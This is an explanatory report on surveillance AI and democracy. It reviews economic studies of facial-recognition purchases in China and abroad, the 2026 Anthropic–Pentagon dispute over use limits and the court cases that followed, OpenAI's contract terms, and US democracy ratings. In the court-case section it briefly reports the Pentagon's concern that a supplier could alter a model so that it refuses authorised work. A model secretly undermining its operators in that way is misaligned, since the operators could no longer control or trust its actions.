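The study provides no evidence about the spending loop either. The researchers considered companies' political connections only to check that they did not explain the growth in software. They did not examine whether companies lobbied officials, hired former police officers or exaggerated the danger of unrest. If the findings are right, a government can want surveillance AI enough to keep buying it even if no supplier tries to influence its decisions.

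Beraja and colleagues write that they do not take China's political stability to be "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". Their estimates support this view, since a police force with one standard deviation more AI than average still faces about three quarters of the unrest that the weather would otherwise bring.

### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad?

The same economists then asked whether other governments could buy this kind of help. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses company announcements and news reports to list 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021 for facial recognition and related technology. Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 of these deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57 countries.

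Mature democracies bought the most, averaging 18 deals each, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. That is partly because they are richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. But 44 per cent of China's deals were with autocracies and weak democracies, compared with 24 per cent of America's.

The researchers compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced products, such as lasers and drones, to control for countries' wealth. Relative to those products, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. The pattern did not appear in China's other advanced exports or in American surveillance AI.

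American companies' own restrictions don't seem to explain the difference. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced relevant bans, and the pattern was visible before the first ban in 2018. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the AI. The researchers could not test whether China subsidises these sales, or whether its products are cheaper or better suited to political control.

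Governments can spend large sums on surveillance technology. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, cites a 2025 estimate that Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia had each spent more than $350 million on Chinese "safe city" surveillance. It also reports that Egypt's new capital has 6,000 facial-recognition cameras, which some people see as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the 2011 uprising. These figures suggest strong demand for the technology, but they do not show whether it has helped governments stay in power.

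### Do they buy when people protest?

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Deals did not increase in the years before the unrest, which the researchers take as a sign that unrest caused the purchases.

That is plausible, especially given the similar finding within China, but yearly data cannot show whether the deals or the protests came first within a year. A government might buy cameras in March and face protests in October, perhaps over something it was already planning when it bought them. The Chinese contracts are better evidence because the researchers could track them by quarter.

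Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more of China's other advanced products in those years, so they were not just trading more with China. They did buy more Chinese weapons, which fits the idea that these governments were arming themselves against their own people.

Autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more American surveillance AI in years of unrest either, but this is weaker evidence because the average one made only 0.8 deals with American companies in 14 years, compared with 2.2 with Chinese ones. With so few deals, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

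### Does democracy decline in the countries that buy?

The economists also compared elections in the buying countries in 2005–2007 and in about 2020. They used an index based on questions such as whether the opposition could run, whether the government harassed it and whether the media favoured those in power. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, the index fell further in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Each extra standard deviation of purchases was associated with a further fall of 0.53 to 0.70 points, which is large given that the standard deviation of the index among such countries is about 0.6. Mature democracies that bought the same technology had no clear decline.

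What the study found about American exports is easy to misread, partly because it has gone through several versions. In the first, from January 2023, Beraja and colleagues found no tendency for American companies to favour autocracies, and had not yet looked at what happened to elections. They added that analysis in September 2023, and found a similar decline among autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States. The abstract, however, mentioned only the lack of bias in American sales (Beraja and colleagues did not include the American result on elections there). In the April 2025 version, Beraja and colleagues report the same American figures as in September 2023. The results for the two countries are:

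| Among autocracies and weak democracies | Chinese AI | American AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra likelihood of buying, relative to mature democracies and other products | 22 percentage points | About zero |
| More purchases in years of unrest? | Yes, 7 to 10 percentage points | None detected |
| Change in election index with more purchases in years of high unrest | −0.53 to −0.70 | −0.54 to −0.68, but much less certain |

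American companies therefore sell less to these governments, and there is no sign that their sales rise with unrest. But when such a government buys from them during unrest, its elections may deteriorate about as much as if it had bought from China. The estimate for American sales is so imprecise that the decline could be due to chance. If the decline is real, it suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality.

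### Why the decline is only a correlation

Beraja and colleagues accept that purchases of surveillance AI may not cause democratic decline, and suggest that both may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control. For example, a president determined to stay in office might ban the main opposition party and order a camera network in the same month. The country's election index would fall and its import figures would rise, but the cameras would not have caused the decline.

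The main comparison also doesn't establish which came first. It compares a country's total purchases over the whole period with the change in its elections over roughly the same period, so a government could have stopped holding fair elections in 2010 and bought its first cameras in 2018. When the researchers looked at changes in the two years after a purchase, they again found a decline. This helps to establish the order of events, but the president in the example may have had the same plan before either the purchase or the ban.

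The index covers only elections, so it doesn't capture changes in the power of courts or legislatures. It may also miss the effect of surveillance that discourages unrest before it starts. An MIT economist told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (*How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere*, 2024) that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" if technology lets them do this. Researchers who counted arrests or deaths at protests could then mistake tighter control for greater freedom.

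Among these countries, the researchers found that only one of the 21 that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during high unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about 11 per cent of the time even if purchases made no difference.

To show that the AI itself harms democracy, researchers would need cases where some governments bought it for reasons unrelated to their political plans. They might compare countries that ordered similar systems in the same year, when financing problems or shipping delays kept some from installing them. If elections, courts and protest movements then fared worse in the countries with working systems, the AI would be a likely cause.

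Case studies can help show how the harm occurs. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* describes a comparison of six systems used in both democracies and autocracies for mass surveillance, predictive policing or manipulating information. But the researchers chose systems in areas where they expected danger and had good information, so the comparison cannot show how often such systems weaken democracy.

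### Why people still protest

Large protests have broken out in countries with extensive surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this is to be expected, because a system that predicts who is dangerous will always make mistakes. A government can adjust the system to flag more people, which angers the innocent, or to flag fewer, which misses some of its real opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

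Better surveillance software misses fewer opponents and flags fewer innocent people, but real opponents are so rare that even a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a city of one million are planning a protest, and a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It will flag 99 of the planners, along with 9,999 people who are planning nothing. The police could make it stricter, so that it wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand but finds only 60 of the planners. Their list would still include about 1,000 innocent people.

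People also adapt by wearing masks, using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials have reasons to distort the data they send upwards. They may hide unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance.

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the app that China introduced during the Covid pandemic as an example. It gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to keep them from protesting about a banking scandal. That November, people in several cities protested against the Covid restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The government lifted most restrictions within weeks, but also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

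Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government stayed in power through extreme violence, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that more than 30,000 people may have died.

These cases are good evidence that surveillance AI cannot always prevent unrest. They are weaker evidence that it doesn't help, because we cannot observe the protests it may have prevented. The findings from *AI-tocracy* are also compatible with large protests. Its data on unrest end in 2020, before the demonstrations against the Covid rules, and removing a quarter of weather-related unrest is far from enough to rule out a national crisis.

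The argument about false alarms also holds only if they harm the ruler. They do if innocent people become angry enough to protest, or if the police waste time investigating them. But a false alarm can also frighten someone into staying at home, which may suit the government just as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that people often censor themselves because they think the system sees everything. They expect this fear to fade once people have watched the system fail, but they support this with examples rather than a statistical test.

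Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating two tasks as one: recognising a person whom the police already suspect, and searching through millions of people to predict who will cause trouble next. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at the first but doubt that it can do the second. Facial recognition is mostly a tool for the first. Police can use it to identify people who attended one protest and discourage them from attending another, even without knowing who will start the next one.

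## What happens when a supplier refuses the government's terms?

A government that wants a surveillance tool needs someone to make it, so a supplier could act as a check by refusing. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The Pentagon signed with a competitor the next day and ordered its contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

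### The refusal

The most detailed public account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. The two sides agree on most of the events it describes.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave commercial customers, including permission to use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But its terms always ruled out "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed its prototype agreement with the company in July 2025.

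That autumn the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model could remove. It objected to mass surveillance partly because, it said, the law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. Experts have long warned about AI's ability to use scattered data that is harmless individually (Fortune, 2026). The invented records on Maria Ruiz and her tenants' union are an example of such data.

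On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the government's terms. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that in a few cases AI "can undermine, rather than defend, democratic values".

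The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as answering emails from other customers.

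### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth followed his announcement with two formal designations under separate laws. One, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared attacks through a globalised technology industry, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Different courts review decisions under the two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

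Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that it wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, a commander would have good reason to object, even if Anthropic always granted the exception.

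In California, Lin temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the government had largely stopped arguing otherwise. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She also found that they had denied the company a fair hearing and gone beyond what the 2010 law allows. She said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

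Lin relied partly on how officials had behaved. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. Those positions may be consistent, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, two days after his memo, to say that "we are very close here" on a contract.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September in the case under the 2018 law, deciding by two votes to one that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not do work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

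This fear makes more sense for future versions of Claude than for the one already running, because Anthropic trains each replacement. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but tests can miss things in any company's models, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. The remaining question was whether officials had good grounds to distrust Anthropic in particular. The Washington judges gave them much more latitude on this than Lin did. When they refused in April to suspend the designation, they described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and said they were reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

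On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

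At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' defence work. Hegseth's wider ban on doing any business with Anthropic is unlawful unless a higher court overturns Lin's decision.

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly supported Anthropic's position hours earlier, and later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon, includes part of the contract. The company said its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's, and that it had told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

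The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", almost the same phrase Anthropic had rejected. It adds limits, but several depend on the law or on the Pentagon's own policy. For example, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". If the Pentagon later required human control in fewer cases, this limit could narrow.

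OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons but not for the "Department policy" mentioned in the clause on human control.

On surveillance, the original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That left room for monitoring with some constraints, and the text didn't make clear whether location records bought from a data broker counted as private. After many AI researchers and policy experts criticised the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on 2 March. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The other says this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance,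 or monitoring", including with purchased personal data. Covering purchased data was a real improvement, because the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought phone location records from brokers.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a different gap. Suppose analysts ask the model to trace everyone connected to a foreign agent, and the results include detailed records on 5,000 Americans. Nobody set out to watch them, so the Pentagon could argue that it had kept to the contract. Anthropic had warned of this problem, saying that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The clause may also fail to protect a foreign student in Ohio, because "U.S. persons" in American surveillance law generally means citizens and permanent residents.

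The three sets of terms would treat some cases quite differently. The examples below are invented, and in each one no law or Pentagon policy forbids the use.

| Case | "All lawful uses" alone | OpenAI's terms after 2 March | Anthropic's two exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use purchased location data to list Americans who attended a protest | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden if it counts as "mass" surveillance |
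| A search for a foreign agent's contacts brings in 5,000 Americans | Allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| A drone picks and attacks targets without anyone approving them | Allowed | Allowed by the wording, but difficult with a cloud-based model | Forbidden |

Anthropic's terms are vague too. People could disagree about how many Americans an agency must monitor before the surveillance counts as "mass", and a company that reserves the right to decide is asking for a lot of trust.

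### Can a supplier enforce its terms?

OpenAI's limits may be easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Anthropic had only a contract, and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Amodei said he did not know whether anyone had used Claude in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI runs its models in the cloud, with its own filters, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It says this lets it check that the Pentagon keeps to the limits.

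If these safeguards work as OpenAI describes, they matter more than the wording. Outsiders cannot tell whether they work. The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained OpenAI's agreement of 27 February, but officials had blacked out the entire section on "System Oversight". OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, though any supplier would think hard before doing that after what happened to Anthropic.

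Another document from the lawsuit called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon could have had a harmless reason for wanting it. The commercial version of Claude once refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But if a model rarely refuses, preventing misuse is left to the contract and the people enforcing it. If OpenAI's account is right, the company did get the Pentagon to change its terms, though on a narrower point and in private.

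OpenAI's promise about intelligence agencies is also narrower than it may sound. OpenAI says the Pentagon confirmed that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services under this contract. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they could do so after a "follow-on modification". Poulson found that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, which has shared a leader with the NSA. That contract doesn't break the promise, because Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency.

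### The rivals and their employees

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI (Financial Radars, *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms*, 2026). Under Hegseth's January order, all seven agreements should allow any lawful use, but most of the wording is secret. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

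Many employees of Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic, signing an open letter that urged their leaders to hold to the same two limits. Some also filed a brief in the Washington case in a personal capacity. The industry's trade associations filed their own brief, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (TechNet, 2026). In California, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026), a free-speech group, joined the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in supporting Anthropic.

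The industry had an interest in the case because the government could punish any other contractor in the same way. But companies that opposed the punishment could still take the work, as OpenAI did in the same week.

### Google in 2018 and 2025

Employee protest had been more effective in 2018, when Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven. Google then promised not to use its AI for certain kinds of surveillance or for technologies mainly intended to injure people. It dropped the promise in 2025, a year after OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service. A company can abandon its policy whenever its leaders change their minds, and its customers and employees may have little say.

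The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven but did not try to cut Google off from other contractors, and by 2022 Google had a share of the military's large cloud contract. Anthropic asked for much less in 2026. It refused only two uses and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Yet it faced a far heavier penalty, and it gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

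The two cases differ in other ways. Employees forced Google's decision in 2018, while Anthropic's leaders made theirs themselves and defended it in public. The Pentagon also depended more on AI in 2026 and was about to go to war with Iran. Two cases under different administrations don't establish a trend, but a company deciding whether to refuse the government's terms now has to consider the Anthropic case.

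### Who should decide?

The government's supporters argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, holds that officials accountable to the public must make decisions about war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or restrict an important technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A company could also use this power against policies that many of Anthropic's supporters favour, for example by refusing to let a tax agency use its software to investigate wealthy people.

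Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private corporations make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility. Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote in March that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas".

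This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose a different supplier, and nobody in the case disputes that it can. It is a much weaker argument for Hegseth's attempt to stop thousands of other companies from dealing with Anthropic. The appeals court upheld a narrower measure, whose justification depends on whether Anthropic might really interfere with its own product.

The opposing argument is that a promise to obey the law protects people only as well as the law does. If Congress has not yet considered what AI can do with purchased data, such a promise may permit things that most legislators would have forbidden. By refusing, a supplier can alert the public to the issue and give legislators time to consider it. Anthropic's refusal had probably helped in this way by 2 March, because OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after several days of public argument about them. If the government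 can severely damage a company for speaking up, the next company may accept the government's terms quietly.

A supplier is still an unreliable check. It has commercial interests, it may be wrong about its technology, and the public cannot vote it out. Legislation on permitted uses would address both sides' main complaint, because elected representatives would set the limits rather than leaving them to a company's conscience.

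### How much bargaining power did Anthropic have?

Claude was hard to replace. In September, more than six months after Trump's order, the Pentagon was still using it for some classified work and expected to finish moving that work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that the command responsible for the Middle East used Claude to help identify targets in Iran after Hegseth's announcement. The phase-out period allowed this use. News reports also said that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April.

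Even so, Anthropic could not keep its two exceptions. The difficulty of switching gave it time, but the Pentagon could sign a replacement supplier in a day and do the technical work over the following months. A company with a less useful product would have had even less power.

Companies do seem to influence the government in other ways. All four AI labs that signed agreements in July 2025 promised to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. Khlaaf regards the forecasts as a conflict of interest, because the labs would be judging their own products. Advice to adopt AI faster also matches what Hegseth already wants, whereas Anthropic was asking officials to accept limits on how they used its models. In this case, suppliers had more influence when they encouraged purchases than when they restricted uses, though one dispute cannot prove that this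 is generally true.

Competition among suppliers decided the outcome, because OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on the same two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use the Defense Production Act, or rely on a weaker model that it could download and run itself.

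## Has contractor influence made any democracy more authoritarian?

No study has shown that contractors' influence made a democracy more authoritarian, but several scholars and campaigners argue that this is happening in the United States. The country's democracy ratings fell in 2025 while its government rapidly expanded its use of military and surveillance AI.

### The case against the contractors

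Bria makes this claim most strongly in *The Authoritarian Stack*. She argues that a group of technology billionaires and investors, including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, no longer has to lobby the government from outside, because the government depends on their companies' software, satellites and drones. She writes that the group aims to become the state's "operating system". Her team's map of the connections covers 245 actors and $45 billion in financial flows, according to a summary, also titled *The Authoritarian Stack*, by FES Future of Work, the programme that funded the study.

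Others hold parts of the same view. *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* (Chen, Park and Pasternack, 2025) argues that technology companies can avoid oversight more easily as they become more closely tied to national security. *The Tech Arms Race is Reshaping Our Lives* (Siatitsa, 2025) extends the warning to Europe, where military suppliers are moving into hospitals and other public services. *The Robots Are Not Here, But AI Is Still Supercharging US Militarism*, published by Common Dreams, questions whether AI weapons work as advertised and presents surveillance, deportations and crackdowns on dissent at home as greater concerns. The political scientist Cas Mudde, quoted by DW, called Palantir's manifesto "Technofascism pure".

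In the strongest version of the argument, people who owned or invested in contractors paid to elect a president and vice-president who wanted fewer limits on their power. The new administration gave some of these backers' associates government posts and bought more of the contractors' products. It then used those products on immigrants and critics, while the contractors' importance to national security protected them from scrutiny.

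Bria maps many of these connections, but her map cannot show what would have happened without them. A similar map of the oil industry would probably have hundreds of links too. She also writes that the Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir "handed control" of core security functions to the company, although the agreement did not commit the Army to buying anything. Coeckelbergh's *Technofascism* (2026) describes "striking resemblances" between current technological change and historical fascism, but resemblances don't establish a cause either.

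Musk's case best supports this argument. He spent more than $280 million in 2024 to support Donald Trump and his allies, more than any other individual, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), an annual rating of political rights and civil liberties. He then led DOGE, a cost-cutting effort that tried to take control of agencies' databases and spending systems. Nord and colleagues list DOGE among the ways the administration removed constraints inside the executive branch. The owner of a major contractor therefore helped weaken checks on the president.

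It is harder to say how much of this influence came from Musk's government contracts, because he was also the richest person in the world and owned X, a large social media platform. His spending was less than 2 per cent of the $16 billion that candidates, parties and outside groups spent on the 2024 elections, and nobody knows whether Trump would have won without it. In 2025 a liberal candidate won a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court even though Musk spent millions more trying to defeat her.

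### How far have the ratings fallen?

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The 2025 score has a considerable margin of error, from 0.51 to 0.62, but that whole range is well below the 2024 score. V-Dem has more than 25,000 yearly observations of countries going back to 1789, and only 36 show a larger one-year drop.

Two other well-known ratings fell much less than V-Dem's. Freedom House lowered its score for the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100 and still calls the country free. The Economist Intelligence Unit's score fell from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, according to figures compiled by the Pew Research Center. V-Dem's index fell further partly because it gives great weight to checks on the executive, while Freedom House spreads its 100 points over 25 questions, only a few of which concern Congress.

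The table below breaks down V-Dem's result by component. The last column shows roughly how much higher the 2025 index would have been if that one component had not fallen, calculated using V-Dem's formula and rounded scores.

| Component | Earlier score | 2025 score | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress's constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Courts' constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 | 0.01 |
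| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Elections and political freedoms | 0.84 (2024) | 0.74 | 0.09 |

The score in the last row fell mainly because the score for freedom of expression dropped from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The score for the quality of elections did not change, because V-Dem reassesses it only in national election years. V-Dem will next reassess it for the 2026 midterms, which Staffan Lindberg, who edited the report, called "a critical test" in a V-Dem Institute statement.

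Freedom House took one point off the US score on each of three questions. The first is whether elected representatives determine policy, and that score fell because of deadlock in Congress and Trump's claims to act without it. The other two are about safeguards against corruption and whether people can express their views "without fear of surveillance or retribution".

### What could AI purchases have affected?

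Surveillance software has little to do with the largest fall in checks on the president. On V-Dem's expert-rated scale from 0 to 4, Congress's score for investigating the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Nord and colleagues blame a Republican majority that gave up its powers to a president of its own party, and they don't mention AI purchases. Contractors may have lobbied to avoid questions about their own products, but that would not explain why Congress also stopped defending its control of foreign aid.

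The fall in freedom of expression also has more obvious causes, none of which required AI. Trump sued the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, the White House took control of which reporters could cover him, and the head of the broadcasting regulator threatened television companies' licences.

AI tools could more plausibly have affected civil rights, given the lawsuits over ICE's use of data platforms. But even if they had caused the entire fall in this component, the index would have been only about 0.02 higher without them. They cannot have caused all of it, because Nord and colleagues also point to deaths in custody, deportations without due process and the gutting of civil rights offices.

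Freedom House's question about fear of surveillance comes closest to the critics' concern. In answer to it, Freedom House reports that the government vetted immigrants' social media, revoked hundreds of visas, and used administrative subpoenas on a large scale to identify protesters and people who criticised immigration enforcement online. AI may have played a part in the vetting, since software can help search millions of posts. But subpoenas are much older than such software, and officials could have sent them to social media companies without buying anything from Palantir.

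V-Dem's ratings cannot rule out harm from AI tools, because its experts may not know about secret surveillance, and harm that is serious for the people affected may barely change a national index. But the ratings suggest that the tools were not the main reason for the decline in 2025.

### Other explanations

Contractors might have had little to do with the decline of American democracy. Leaders and their parties could have driven both the decline and the purchases, or real threats could have driven the spending. Contractors could simply have adapted to whoever was in power. Or AI may have become useful at about the time that democracy began to decline for other reasons. These explanations lead to different predictions about timing and which agencies buy more.

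| Explanation | Timing | Agencies that should buy more |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' influence causes the drift | Checks weaken after companies gain influence, whichever party governs | Those where contractors are most influential, especially the Pentagon |
| Leaders and parties drive both | Checks and purchases change soon after an election | Those that carry out the leader's priorities, such as ICE |
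| Real threats drive spending | Purchases follow wars or a rival's build-up | The armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Contractors adapt to whoever governs | Companies change their hiring, donations and policies after an election | Those the new government favours |
| The trends coincide | Purchases rise as the technology improves, whatever happens to checks | Many kinds, including those with no power to arrest anyone |

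The timing of the decline best fits the explanation based on leaders and parties. In figures compiled by the Pew Research Center, V-Dem's index stayed at 0.84 or 0.85 from 2007 to 2015. It fell from 0.83 in 2016 to 0.75 in 2017, Trump's first year in office, and reached 0.73 in 2020. It then rose to 0.79 by 2023, under Joe Biden. AI companies' defence lobbying and the Pentagon's use of OTs grew strongly over roughly the same decade, under both presidents. If contractors' influence were the main cause, the index should have kept falling under Biden.

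Trump's actions in office don't explain the whole decline, because the index had already dropped to 0.75 by the end of 2024, before he returned. Nord and colleagues think his attacks on the media during the campaign were among the likely reasons for that earlier drop, which is still an explanation based on a politician's conduct.

Some agencies' purchases also followed the leader's priorities. Palantir had supplied ICE's main case system since 2014, but its revenue from the agency rose steeply after Trump's second inauguration, when mass deportation became government policy. The company's influence had not grown enough in those few months to explain so large an increase.

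Military threats explain the Pentagon's purchases better than they explain purchases for domestic use. The Pentagon buys drones and targeting systems partly because it is concerned about China. Military threats do not explain why ICE wanted dossiers on people in Oregon, unless illegal immigration counts as a threat of the same kind. They also give Congress no reason to stop investigating the president, since a country that faces a dangerous enemy has, if anything, more need to know whether its weapons work.

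There is good evidence that contractors adapt to whoever holds power. Palantir worked for ICE under Barack Obama and hired well-connected Democrats in 2026, and the largest defence donors support both parties. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all announced partnerships with defence-tech firms within six weeks of Trump's election victory in 2024. But such partnerships usually take months to negotiate, so some talks probably began before the election. Musk and Thiel do not fit this explanation well, because they backed particular politicians before those politicians held power.

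Part of the pattern is probably also coincidence. Health and tax agencies have bought data platforms too, and Chen and colleagues describe an effort to put AI tools into every federal agency. The government would probably be buying much more AI in 2026 under any president. A president with more respect for the courts might have bought the same software and used it differently.

That possibility exposes a weakness in the timing test. Surveillance tools might do no harm for ten years and then become dangerous when a leader wants to use them against opponents. Purchases under Obama and Biden could therefore have contributed to abuses under Trump, even though the index did not fall when the government signed the contracts. This version of the argument does not assume that contractors schemed, but supporting it requires evidence that officials used the tools to do something they could not have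 done otherwise. The case of the observers in Maine is some evidence of this, but not enough.

### The garrison state

American writers worried about the military's political power before most of today's contractors existed. *The Garrison State* (1941), an article by the political scientist Harold Lasswell, described a possible future in which specialists in violence would become the most powerful group in society. According to a summary in Petersen's MIT course notes (*Lecture 2*, 2003), these rulers would learn to manage civilian affairs, govern autocratically, spread propaganda and force some of their opponents to work. Lasswell thought this outcome probable but not inevitable.

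Lasswell expected soldiers to gain power at the expense of business people, whereas Bria fears that business people are taking over functions of the state. But Lasswell also described mixed forms of government in which "the monopolists of party and market power" shared control. These forms are closer to today's concern, although he treated them as stages on the way to military rule.

The United States spent half a century preparing for a war with the Soviet Union without becoming a garrison state. War, or the threat of it, usually strengthens governments, because they raise taxes, conscript soldiers, direct industry and suppress dissent. Friedberg (2000) argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* that Americans' suspicion of state power, which was built into their institutions and shared by many of their politicians, limited these pressures.

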